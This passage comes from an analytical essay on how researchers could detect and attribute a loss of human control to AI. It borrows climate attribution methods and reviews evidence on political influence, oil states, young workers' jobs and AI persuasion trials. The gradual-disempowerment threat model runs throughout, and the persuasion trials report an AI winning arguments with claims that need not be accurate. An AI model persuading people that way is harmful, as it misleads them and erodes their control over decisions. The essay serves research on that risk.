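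There are no tested equations of this kind for society. To calculate the 85 per cent in the ministry example, a researcher would have to know which laws parliament would have passed without AI, how many officials the ministry would have hired, and how many fixed rules the public would have tolerated. No economic or political model has a comparable record of predicting how institutions change over decades.

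The records are also short. *Linking local impacts to changes in climate* (Hansen, Stone and colleagues, 2016), a guide to tracing the local effects of climate change, counts a trend as a change in climate only if it lasts about 20 years or more. The public has had access to ChatGPT only since late 2022. Even several years of monthly figures from before and after a ministry adopted AI might cover only one or two changes of government, which is too few to show how much its decision-making varies without AI.

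A comparison group can sometimes replace a model. In a medical trial, patients who take a placebo show what would have happened without the drug. This works only if the drug does not reach them, but AI also affects people and organisations that do not use it. Suppose applicants start using chatbots to write long appeals, and the ministry without AI copes by deciding simple cases with fixed rules. Its human-led share falls from 91 to 88 per cent because of AI. The difference between the two ministries is then 8 points instead of 11.

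Markets have similar effects. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills once a task looks likely to be automated, even before any machine can do it. A firm without AI could therefore lose its skilled staff in anticipation of automation. A country that rejected AI would still have to respond to rivals that used it. The officials in both ministries also read the same news and watch the same films, some of which are made with AI. As AI spreads, it becomes harder to find a group that it has not affected.

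### How climate researchers handle changing societies

Climate researchers face the same difficulty when they study how a warmer climate affects farms, cities and public health. According to the IPCC text on ISIpedia, the main challenge in explaining changes in the climate itself is separating human influence from internal variability. In explaining effects on society, the main challenge is often separating climate change from other outside causes, such as changes in land use or water management. Those other causes may also change the baseline over time.

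Hansen and colleagues follow an approach that Stone and others proposed in 2013 and that the IPCC's Working Group II, which assesses the effects of climate change, used in its 2014 report. To detect an effect, researchers must show that a system has moved beyond its baseline, meaning how it would have behaved without climate change. This is stricter than the test for the climate itself, where a change only has to exceed ordinary fluctuations. A farming region may change constantly because of new seeds, prices and laws, so a trend in its harvests is by itself weak evidence of an effect of climate change. Researchers have to examine the other causes before they can claim to have detected an effect, so they cannot fully separate detection from attribution.

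Their procedure has five steps:

1. State which effect of climate change to look for, ideally on the basis of theory or evidence from elsewhere.
2. Show that the local climate has changed.
3. Work out how the system would have behaved without that change.
4. Show that the observed change fits the expected effect and that other causes alone cannot explain it.
5. Estimate how much climate change contributed compared with the other causes.

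The third step is the hardest, because nobody can observe the baseline. Hansen and colleagues suggest constructing it from statistics, from similar systems elsewhere, or from knowledge, numerical or not, of how the system works. They also show how an unnoticed change in the baseline can mislead researchers. If a new policy improves harvests while warming reduces them by the same amount, harvests follow their earlier trend and the effect of warming is hidden. If harvests fall mainly because of a change in subsidies, researchers may blame the climate for most of the loss. Similarly, a campaign to hire more officials could hide the effect of AI on the ministry, and new fixed rules could make that effect look larger than it is.

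People also adapt. A city that opens cooling centres after a deadly heatwave may record fewer deaths in the next one, even if it is hotter. A parliament that restricts AI after an early warning could likewise keep the indicator steady, and a later researcher might conclude that the warning was false.

Confidence in the results varies, and some of the most confident conclusions concern nature, for example that species have moved towards the poles. The IPCC wrote in 2007 that effects on human systems were emerging but often hard to discern because of adaptation and causes other than climate. In its 2022 report, Working Group II had medium confidence that climate change had slowed the growth of farm productivity worldwide over the previous 50 years. Productivity still rose. If a field's yield grew from 4 to 6 tonnes per hectare but would have reached 6.5 without climate change, it is 2 tonnes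 above its past level but 0.5 tonnes below the counterfactual baseline. The same report found that other causes dominate in violent conflict within countries and that the statistical link with climate is weak.

Conflict is more like human control than wheat is, because both depend on institutions and on what people believe. The comparison may still make research on AI look easier than it is, since researchers who study the effects of climate change can measure temperature directly.

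### Was there human control to lose?

To use a past level as the baseline, researchers need to know how much influence people had before AI. Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's economies, cultures and states are "fairly aligned" with what people want, although they do not claim these systems are just or satisfy everyone. Whether ordinary people bring about the outcomes they want is a separate question. Researchers have made a well-known attempt to answer it for the United States.

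Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, studied 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, where households earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

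They then used regression to estimate how strongly adoption depended on each group's position. Each coefficient below is the change in the predicted probability of adoption when a group's support goes from its lowest to its highest level.

| Group | Considered alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

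Average citizens appear influential only when the regression leaves out the other two groups. With those groups held neutral, a policy had about a 30 per cent chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens supported it. If support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, the chance rose from 18 to 45 per cent. Gilens and Page conclude that average citizens have little or no independent influence. Average citizens still often get what they want, which Gilens and Page call "democracy by coincidence", because their preferences correlate with those of the affluent at 0.78 after correction for survey error.

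That correlation is also the study's main weakness, since it is hard to separate the influence of two groups that usually agree. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, tested the method on artificial data in which he had set each group's influence. When he gave average citizens a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the estimate was still practically zero in over 20 per cent of trials. The method worked much better when he made the two groups' preferences less alike. Gilens published a response, so this result is in dispute.

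Bashir also found that middle-income Americans got their way in 47 per cent of the 185 cases in which the average preferences of the two income groups were opposed. This contradicts the popular summary of the study, that the rich almost always win such disagreements. However, it does not show that middle-income Americans had influence. They preferred the status quo more often than the affluent did, and American institutions make any change difficult, so they may often have won because policy stayed the same.

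Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), argued that even where middle-income and rich Americans differ, policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the rich. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, and Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that two groups can be equally well represented even when their levels of support differ. Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Outcomes can match people's wishes even when Dahl's M, the difference that people's actions make, is zero.

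Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, criticises a related method that Gilens used in earlier work. Gilens had looked only at policies on which two income groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points, which seems a sensible way to see whose wishes count. A reader's example on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog shows the danger. Suppose politicians give equal weight to the poor and the rich:

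| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Someone who looked only at B and C would see support among the poor rise from 30 to 70 per cent with no effect on adoption, and would conclude that the poor had no influence. The same reasoning would lead them to conclude that the rich had no influence either.

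In the real data, policies that the affluent liked more than the poor did were also more likely to pass at any given level of support. Together with the restriction to policies with a gap, this makes the affluent look more influential and the poor less so. When Enns allowed for this, the coefficient for people at the 10th income percentile rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the coefficient for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. He thinks these data are not enough to establish whether the two groups have equal influence. He also points out that a family at the 90th percentile might be two schoolteachers in California, so the data don't measure the influence of billionaires.

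Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, accepts the statistical point but doubts that it changes the political conclusion much. He suggests that if policies the affluent prefer pass more often, that sounds like an advantage. Enns answers that it would be a different kind of advantage from the one Gilens described, and perhaps not an advantage at all. Gelman and Enns agree that the very rich probably have more influence than other people and that average citizens have some. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that average Americans had no influence before AI, nor does it provide a reliable estimate of how much they had.

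If average citizens had only slight influence, researchers would struggle to detect its loss. The estimate of 0.03 in Gilens and Page has a standard error of 0.08, so the 95 per cent range runs from about −0.13 to 0.19. If someone repeated the study in 2040 with the same precision, the two results would have to differ by roughly 0.2 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If their influence started out smaller than that, average citizens could lose all of it without the studies showing the loss.

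The affluent and the organised groups that shape policy now would then have the most to lose. Ordinary people could still be harmed. Suppose the affluent always get their way, and average citizens agree with them on 80 of 100 policies. The citizens get what they want on those 80 policies without having any influence. If AI-run companies took the place of the affluent and citizens agreed with those companies on only 50 policies, the citizens would get what they want on 30 fewer policies, although they had no influence in either case. A study of human control would therefore have to track both how often people get what they want and how much influence they have.

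### Oil states as a precedent

The US government depended on its citizens' work and taxes throughout the period, so the American data also cannot show whether governments treat people well because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues look to rentier states, which are funded largely by oil or other income that does not come from their citizens' work. They argue that people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and that the government can spend its wealth on keeping the elite and the army loyal. Such countries could be a comparison group for a future in which governments are funded by taxes on AI companies.

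Kulveit and colleagues offer these states as an example but do not test the claim, and political scientists disagree about it. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), objected that countries with oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. They followed countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that governments only began to capture most of the oil income in the 1970s, and that oil did hinder democracy afterwards. The answer thus depends partly on whether one compares an oil state with other countries or with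 its own past, and on which period of its past one uses.

Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Established democracies that adopt AI might resemble Norway more than they resemble a monarchy that developed on oil money. But every oil state still needs people as soldiers, police and officials, and AI might replace those as well. So although Norway shows that a government can become less dependent on its taxpayers without becoming less democratic, we can't infer from it what happens when a government no longer depends on people for anything.

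### Shifting baselines

People may forget even a past level that researchers could measure. Daniel Pauly, a fisheries scientist, described this problem in *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995). Each generation of fisheries scientists measured losses from the fish stocks at the start of their own careers, so the baseline fell as the stocks shrank. Pauly mentions a colleague's grandfather who in the 1920s complained of bluefin tuna tangling themselves in his mackerel nets off Denmark. Scientists who had never heard such stories could set their baseline too low.

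Suppose the human-led share of the ministry's decisions falls by 10 points every twenty years, from 95 per cent to 85, 75 and then 65. An official who serves for twenty years sees only 10 points of the 30-point loss. If people objected only to losses of more than 15 points, nobody would object. The ideal level can shift in the same way, because how much control people consider reasonable depends partly on how much they have experienced.

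With AI, the baseline could shift within a few years. An official who starts work in 2026 may never have written a report without AI, so she would have no memory of unaided work to compare with.

Climate scientists avoid this by comparing every year with the same period, 1850–1900, which nobody alive remembers. A ministry could similarly record, before it adopts AI, who makes which decisions, how long they spend on each one, and how many planted errors they catch. For organisations that already use AI, researchers would have to reconstruct the earlier level from old files and interviews with retired staff. A fixed record would let later officials see all 30 points of the loss, but it would not show what caused the decline, and people could still dispute the choice of date.

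## Attributing a change to AI rather than to other causes

Even if a ministry had recorded every decision for decades, it would still have to find out why people now make fewer of them. This is hard when two causes produce nearly the same pattern, as in the following example. All figures in the example are invented.

AI and outsourcing both reduce human influence in banking and insurance. AI's fingerprint is a loss of 1 in each sector, while the fingerprint of outsourcing is a loss of 1 in banking and 0.9 in insurance. Researchers measure losses of 0.8 in banking and 0.78 in insurance, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. If a is the scaling factor for AI and c the one for outsourcing, then

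a + c = 0.8

a + 0.9c = 0.78

The solution is a = 0.6 and c = 0.2, so AI appears to have caused three quarters of the loss in banking. But c is the small difference between the two measurements divided by 0.1, which multiplies their noise by ten. The standard error is 1.35 for a and 1.41 for c, so the 95 per cent range for a is about −2.1 to 3.3. If the measured loss in insurance had been 0.70, less than one standard deviation lower, the solution would have been a = −0.2 and c = 1, and AI would appear to have slightly increased human influence.

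The total is much more certain. In banking, a + c is the measured loss, 0.8, with a range of 0.6 to 1.0, so the researchers have detected a loss, but they cannot attribute it.

A single measurement from a third sector that outsources as much as banking but uses no AI would cut the standard error of *a* to 0.12. Without such a sector, the researchers would need about 130 pairs like banking and insurance to reach the same standard error.

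### The dispute over young workers

Economists have faced this problem in trying to tell whether AI has affected the jobs of young Americans. Losing a job is different from losing control, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of people's influence comes from being needed as workers. Researchers can hardly tell whether AI has reduced that influence until they can tell whether it has reduced the demand for workers.

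In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

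Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, though a general slump in software or customer service should have hurt them too. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, and they did not leave exposed jobs at a higher rate than other jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then allowed for other differences between occupations, using firms they could follow from 2018. The table compares employment growth among young workers in the most and least exposed groups.

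| Difference allowed for | Gap in growth, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains a little. Controlling for education halves the gap. With all three controls, the 95 per cent range runs from about −19 to 3 points, so chance could account for the remaining gap. If the pandemic harmed the education of recent graduates, researchers should control for education. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university, controlling for education removes part of the effect they want to measure.

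Employment trends before ChatGPT also make attribution harder. During the pandemic, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by late 2022. The remaining 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, which a return to normal would not have done.

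The ADP firms may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey's uncertainty range includes zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where a change in the survey's weighting may account for some of the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their results are descriptive and do not estimate a causal effect of AI.

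### Remote work as a rival cause

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that such studies may have mistaken the effect of remote work for that of AI. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms have less reason to hire them. It is also most common in the occupations most exposed to AI. Across 683 occupations, exposure to remote work and exposure to AI have a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers are near the top of both rankings, and electricians are near the bottom.

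The data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In one analysis, by state and occupation, each standard deviation of exposure to AI was associated with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. For exposure to remote work, the fall was 1.69 points. When both were included in the same regression, the estimate for AI shrank to 0.41 points, while the estimate for remote work shrank only to 1.42.

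The overlap is far less severe here than in the invented banking example. Statisticians measure it with the variance inflation factor, the number by which overlap between causes multiplies the variance of an estimate. The factor is 362 in the banking example but stays below 2.4 in Lambert and Schindler's main regressions, where it widens the standard errors by about half. It should therefore be possible to separate the two causes with these data, if the exposures measure what they are supposed to.

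That condition may not hold. When two causes are correlated, a regression tends to attribute some of the effect of the less accurately measured one to the other. The remote work measure comes from job advertisements that offered it, while the AI measure comes from a language model's estimates of what AI could do. Lambert and Schindler tested this with simulations and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly poor to produce their result. They also found that firms which had offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors than similar firms which had not. They could not run the same test for AI because they had no equally broad record of which firms had adopted it.

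Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline after they allowed for remote work. They suggest that the two studies disagree because they used different data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and identified juniors by role and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and defined young workers by age. A 35-year-old who starts again as a junior programmer would count as a junior in Lambert and Schindler's study but not as a young worker in the payroll study.

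Other findings support remote work as an explanation. Fortune (2026) reports Federal Reserve research which found that remote work could account for up to 64 per cent of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. Temple University (2026) describes a study in which the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

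It is unclear whether junior hiring began to fall too early for AI to be the cause. The Harvard economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, argues that the fall began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. He bases this on a chart by Lambert and Schindler, who date the break to late 2022. Employ America, a policy research group, points out that only 3.7 per cent of American firms reported using AI as late as September 2023, which makes AI an unlikely cause of the earliest losses. According to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026), the Stanford team has since allowed that AI's meaningful effects may have started as late as 2024. This makes their account more plausible but harder to test, because more rival causes are consistent with a start date anywhere in a two-year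 period.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI probably did not cause the rise in unemployment among young graduates, since unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a slow economy could have raised unemployment for everyone while AI added to it in some occupations, and because the gap in the payroll data also appears in occupations with few graduates.

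Studies from other countries have mostly found smaller effects or none. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), asked Danish workers whether they used AI chatbots and linked their answers to official employment records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found almost no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out changes of more than about 2 per cent. Asking workers directly avoids guessing who is exposed to AI, but the earnings of people with jobs can't show that a firm decided not to hire someone, which is how the American gap arose.

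*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) summarises three more studies. Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American graduates. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found a negative but statistically insignificant link between AI exposure and young people's employment after allowing for remote work and the recession. Ando and colleagues examined job advertisements in 110 economies and found a relative decline in advertisements for exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but the decline was not significantly larger for junior posts.

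The evidence shows that young workers in AI-exposed occupations have fallen behind at the firms in the ADP data. AI may well be one of the causes, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the gap it caused.

### What would decide it

Occupations exposed to only one of the two causes would help separate them, just as the third sector does in the invented example. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists are highly exposed to AI but can rarely work from home. Family therapists and lawyers can work from home but are relatively little exposed to AI. If AI is the main cause, job prospects should worsen for young tellers but not for young therapists, and if remote work is the main cause, the reverse should happen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower growth in the more exposed occupations even among jobs that people cannot do remotely, which is evidence that AI is a cause. Lambert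 and Schindler could run the same comparison on their hiring data, and agreement between the two datasets would be more informative than another control variable in either.

Another test would compare hiring across firms. If remote work is responsible, firms that call their staff back to the office should start hiring beginners again, whether or not they use AI. If AI is responsible, hiring should fall most where firms use it to automate tasks. There is some evidence for this too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude and found that employment of young workers fell by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation of automated use, but did not fall significantly with collaborative use. Remote work does not obviously explain this difference. However, the firms in the ADP data are anonymous, so the team could not check which of them had adopted AI.

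Even with that information, comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can mislead, because the two groups differ in other ways. A company in trouble might buy AI software and stop hiring for the same reason. A supplier could avoid this problem by choosing firms at random for early access, and researchers could then compare their hiring with that of the firms still waiting.

The causes may also be impossible to separate completely. Deming suggests that remote work made AI easier to adopt by turning junior office work into written tasks that a machine could read. If a firm would not have adopted AI without first going remote, and would have kept its junior staff if it had gone remote without AI, then the loss of those jobs required both. A regression that adds the two effects together would still give each a share of the loss, even though no part of it was due to one cause alone.

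### Where AI leaves a sharper mark

Attribution is much easier when AI produces a pattern that hardly anything else would. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) examined more than 15 million abstracts of biomedical papers published from 2010 to 2024. Its method comes from studies of excess deaths during the pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

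For each word, they extended the 2021–2022 trend in its frequency to 2024, leaving out 2023 because ChatGPT might already have affected the abstracts by then. For example, if a word appeared in 10 of every 10,000 abstracts in 2021 and in 11 in 2022, its expected frequency in 2024 would be 13, and an actual frequency of 40 would be an excess of 27. The word "delves" appeared more than 25 times as often as expected.

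They also estimated that AI had altered at least 13.5 per cent of abstracts in 2024, and the figure reaches 40 per cent in some groups of papers. The method compares how many abstracts were expected to contain at least one word from a list of such markers with how many did. For example, if 20 per cent were expected to and 33.5 per cent did, then something had changed at least 13.5 per cent of abstracts. The estimates are lower bounds because an abstract that AI rewrote without using any of the markers is not counted.

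The kind of word that becomes more common helps to rule out other causes. The pandemic also brought a surge of new words, but they were mostly terms for the subject itself, as one would expect when researchers take up a new topic. The excess words of 2024 were mostly style words such as "delve", which a new research topic would not explain.

People may also have begun to talk like chatbots. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, by Yakura and colleagues, first identified the words ChatGPT favours by having it revise human-written texts. This gave the researchers a fingerprint before they looked at any speech, much as climate scientists get theirs from model runs. An early version of the study analysed about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube and found that speakers used words such as "meticulous", "realm" and "adept" up to 51 per cent more often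 in the 18 months after ChatGPT's release than in the three years before. A later version, which added more than 700,000 podcast episodes, again found an abrupt increase. Some speakers may have read out AI-written scripts, though that is less likely in a conversational podcast.

These studies provide good evidence that AI has influenced how people write and speak, but neither measures a loss of control. A Brazilian biologist who asks a chatbot to correct her English still chooses what to study and what to conclude, and the corrections may bring her paper more readers. Another scientist might let the chatbot decide which of his findings matters most. Both abstracts could contain "delves" and would then count equally towards the 13.5 per cent.

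Words that signal AI-assisted writing, such as "delve", may also become less common as AI's influence grows. Writers who have heard that "delve" looks suspicious can delete it, and newer models may prefer other words. A drop in the use of these words could therefore mean either that people have gone back to writing without AI or that its help has become harder to detect.

### What randomised trials add

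In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who is exposed to a cause, so other causes affect both groups equally on average. The researchers can therefore estimate the effect of that cause without identifying its fingerprint or listing the other possible causes.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four such experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner (an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, or a chatbot that discussed something neutral) and rated the policy again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. Compared with the neutral chat, the debaters shifted opinions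 by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The team also tested which feature of the AI gave it an advantage. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to have come from fitting more claims into a conversation, and the claims did not have to be accurate.

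Another experiment measured what people did with real money by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a professional fundraiser caused the average gift to rise by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI caused it to rise by 21.3 pence.

Rost and Stephany applied the same logic to jobs. They asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that they needed more staff, and chose at random whether the work was routine or required judgement. When the work required judgement, managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. The type of work caused this difference, but the experiment measured what managers said about an imaginary vacancy.

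### Why individual effects do not add up to a social one

Hackenburg and colleagues give several reasons not to multiply the effect on one person by the number of people. One is that few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes, the median conversation length in the first experiment, discussing a policy with a chatbot. If a tenth of voters did so, a shift of 12.9 points in each of them would move the average across all voters by 1.3 points.

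The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the team contacted again five to ten months later. By then, the same campaign's effect on average opinion would be about 0.2 points. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, or people might get used to them and stop listening, but the trial cannot show which.

Opposing campaigns can both use AI. If one campaign's chatbot moves voters 5 points to the left and the other's moves them 5 points to the right, voters' average position does not change. A study of either chatbot alone would measure its effect correctly but give the wrong prediction for the election.

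Competition has a similar effect in the labour market. Suppose 100 people apply for 50 jobs, and researchers give half of them an AI that improves their applications. If 30 of the AI users get jobs, compared with 20 of the others, the AI has clearly helped its users. But if all 100 applicants had the AI, 50 would still get jobs. The trial measures an advantage over applicants without the AI, and that advantage disappears when every applicant has the AI.

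The total effect of AI can also be larger than the sum of its individual effects. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if all campaigns depend on the same few AI systems, the companies that supply them gain power by deciding which positions the systems can be used to argue for. The campaigns' effects might cancel out, leaving opinions unchanged, while control over public debate passed to the suppliers. Similarly, an official who approves an AI's recommendation may lose little by it, but if every official in every ministry does the same, nobody may be left to notice a mistake they all share.

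To measure such effects, researchers would have to randomise whole towns, markets or ministries. A government could introduce an AI system in 20 of 40 districts, chosen at random, a year before the rest and compare how often residents in each group succeeded in changing a decision. The comparison would include the effects that people in the same district have on one another, but it would miss changes to national politics, which reach all 40 districts.

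### What a fingerprint of disempowerment might look like

For effects on a whole society, researchers would have to return to observation, and they would need to know what patterns a loss of human influence through AI should produce. Nobody has established such a pattern, but the table lists four candidates that follow from the argument of Kulveit and colleagues or from the methods above.

| Expected pattern | What could mimic it | What might tell them apart |
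|---|---|---|
| Losses follow the order in which sectors automate | Outsourcing, remote work and older software, which affect many of the same jobs | Sectors where the law delays AI but not the other causes |
| Elections continue, but policy follows public opinion less | Wealthy donors, or a government that weakens courts and the press | Whether the change is largest where the state has replaced most staff |
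| Output and tax revenue rise while wages fall as a share of income | An oil boom, offshoring or weaker unions | Whether the fall follows AI use among firms in the same industry |
| Decisions stop when an AI system fails, because staff can no longer make them | Dependence on ordinary software | Whether staff can still decide with all the files but no AI |

The order in which sectors are automated is the most obvious candidate, because researchers can write it down in advance. If translation is automated first, then insurance claims, then teaching, human influence should decline in that order too. With three sectors, the probability of the right order occurring by chance is 1 in 6, which is above the 10 per cent threshold that climate scientists give as an example. With four sectors it is 1 in 24, and with five it is 1 in 120.

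Even if chance is excluded, something other than AI could have caused the change. Translators worked on computers, from home and for foreign clients long before teachers did, so AI and outsourcing may spread through occupations in nearly the same order. Their fingerprints would then be as hard to tell apart as (1, 1) and (1, 0.9) in the earlier example. Researchers would learn more from an exception, such as a country whose law requires a person to decide insurance claims. If claims handlers there kept their influence even though their employers outsourced as much as those in other countries, outsourcing would be a less likely explanation for the loss of influence elsewhere.

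Researchers would also have to rank sectors by how automated they are before looking at where people have lost influence. If they instead looked at the losses first and assumed that those sectors were the most automated, they would always find a match between automation and lost influence.

The political pattern is harder to attribute to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep their formal rights after losing political influence, but leaders in many countries have already weakened democracy without AI while still holding elections. Gilens and Page found that average citizens had little independent influence on policy in data ending in 2002, so the same finding in 2030 would not be evidence of a change.

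AI outages offer a cleaner comparison because their timing is usually unrelated to politics or the economy. If an AI supplier's servers fail for a day, a benefits office whose staff can still do the work should slow down, while one whose staff have lost the skills should stop. Stopping would show that the office depends on AI, but not necessarily that people have lost control.

Each candidate sign is weak evidence on its own, but several together would be more convincing if no single rival cause could explain them all. For example, outsourcing might affect sectors in the order expected from AI and lower the wage share, but it would not explain why offices stop working when an AI model fails.

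### AI or the people who deploy it

Attributing a loss of human influence to AI leaves open how much of the loss is due to the people and firms that chose to use AI. Climate scientists estimate how much warming greenhouse gases have caused, and others then work out who emitted them. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, so they can divide the warming among countries by counting tonnes. Human influence has no such unit, and often neither AI nor the decision to use it has an effect without the other.

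Take an insurer with 100 claims handlers. The table shows how many would lose their jobs under each combination of technology and policy.

| | Managers protect jobs | Managers cut costs |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 0 | 40, through outsourcing |
| AI available | 0 | 100 |

The managers cut costs, AI is available, and all 100 handlers lose their jobs. Without AI, 60 of them would have kept their jobs, and if the managers had protected jobs, all 100 would have. So AI made a difference of 60 jobs and the managers made a difference of 100. The sum, 160, can correctly exceed the 100 jobs lost because 60 of the losses needed both causes and are counted under each.

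The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides such a total by averaging what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could arrive. AI adds 0 if it comes before the cost-cutting and 60 if it comes afterwards, so its share is 30. The managers' share is the average of 40 and 100, or 70. The shares add up to 100, but the rule is a convention for sharing credit, and no further data about the insurer could confirm it. The undivided figures are more useful in practice. A legislator considering a ban on AI in claims handling needs the 60, and one considering stronger protection against dismissal needs the 100.

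Competition can make the managers' contribution look smaller than it is. Like the hammer manufacturer in the CBS News example, an insurer that protects its staff may lose its customers to cheaper rivals, and then the handlers lose their jobs anyway. An analyst who looked at firms one at a time would conclude that AI alone was responsible, although the jobs would remain if all the insurers protected them.

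Managers can also act on what they expect AI to do. In a survey before their experiment, Rost and Stephany found that the participating managers, on average, expected AI to reduce their hiring over the following two years, more so for beginners than for experienced staff. If a firm stops recruiting because it expects software to do the work, and the software then fails, a belief about AI caused the job losses. Statistics that link AI exposure to hiring would still include those losses in AI's effect.

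Researchers can sometimes separate the effect of an AI system from the effect of its users by changing one and keeping the other fixed. To study persuasion, they could give the same model to two opposing campaigns with equivalent instructions. If both campaigns did equally well, any later shift in opinion would depend on who used the model more and what they asked it to say. If the model argued less persuasively for one side no matter who gave the instructions, the difference would come from the model. Researchers would then need evidence from inside the company that made it to find out whether the company intended this.

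## What the lack of an agreed metric does to thresholds

A government that knew how much influence people had lost, and how much of the loss AI had caused, would still have to decide when to act. A threshold lets it decide in advance. For example, where the speed limit is 50 km/h, a police officer does not have to argue with each driver about whether 70 is dangerous.

The speed limit has a variable (speed), a value (50), a baseline (the road, rather than the other traffic), a measuring rule (a calibrated camera, with a small allowance for error) and someone obliged to act (the police and the courts). A sceptic about thresholds for human control could argue as follows:

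1. A threshold binds people only if they have agreed on a variable, a value, a baseline, a measuring rule and who must act.
2. People have not agreed on a variable for human control.
3. So when a society reaches a threshold for human control, anyone who would lose by acting can deny that it has done so.

The first premise is too strong. The law requires surgeons to take reasonable care but doesn't define that care with a number. A court decides whether a surgeon met the standard, and its ruling binds her because people have agreed on who judges, even though they haven't agreed on what to measure. A law could likewise require every ministry to give citizens an effective way to correct its software's decisions, and let courts decide what counts as effective. But courts act only after someone complains about a particular decision, so they are poorly suited to stopping a loss that builds up through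 thirty years of lawful decisions.

The second premise holds for whole societies, where researchers have not settled whether to measure influence, power, control or agency. It need not hold for narrower quantities. For example, two inspectors can agree on how many planted errors an official stopped, and a ministry could set a minimum of 90 per cent. The inspectors might still disagree about the test's construct validity, in this case whether an office that passes is really under human control.

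The conclusion follows from the premises, but people dispute thresholds even when they agree on what to measure. The sceptic would have to show that a disputed threshold is not worth having, or that disputes about human control would be much worse than disputes about other thresholds.

### Two invented countries

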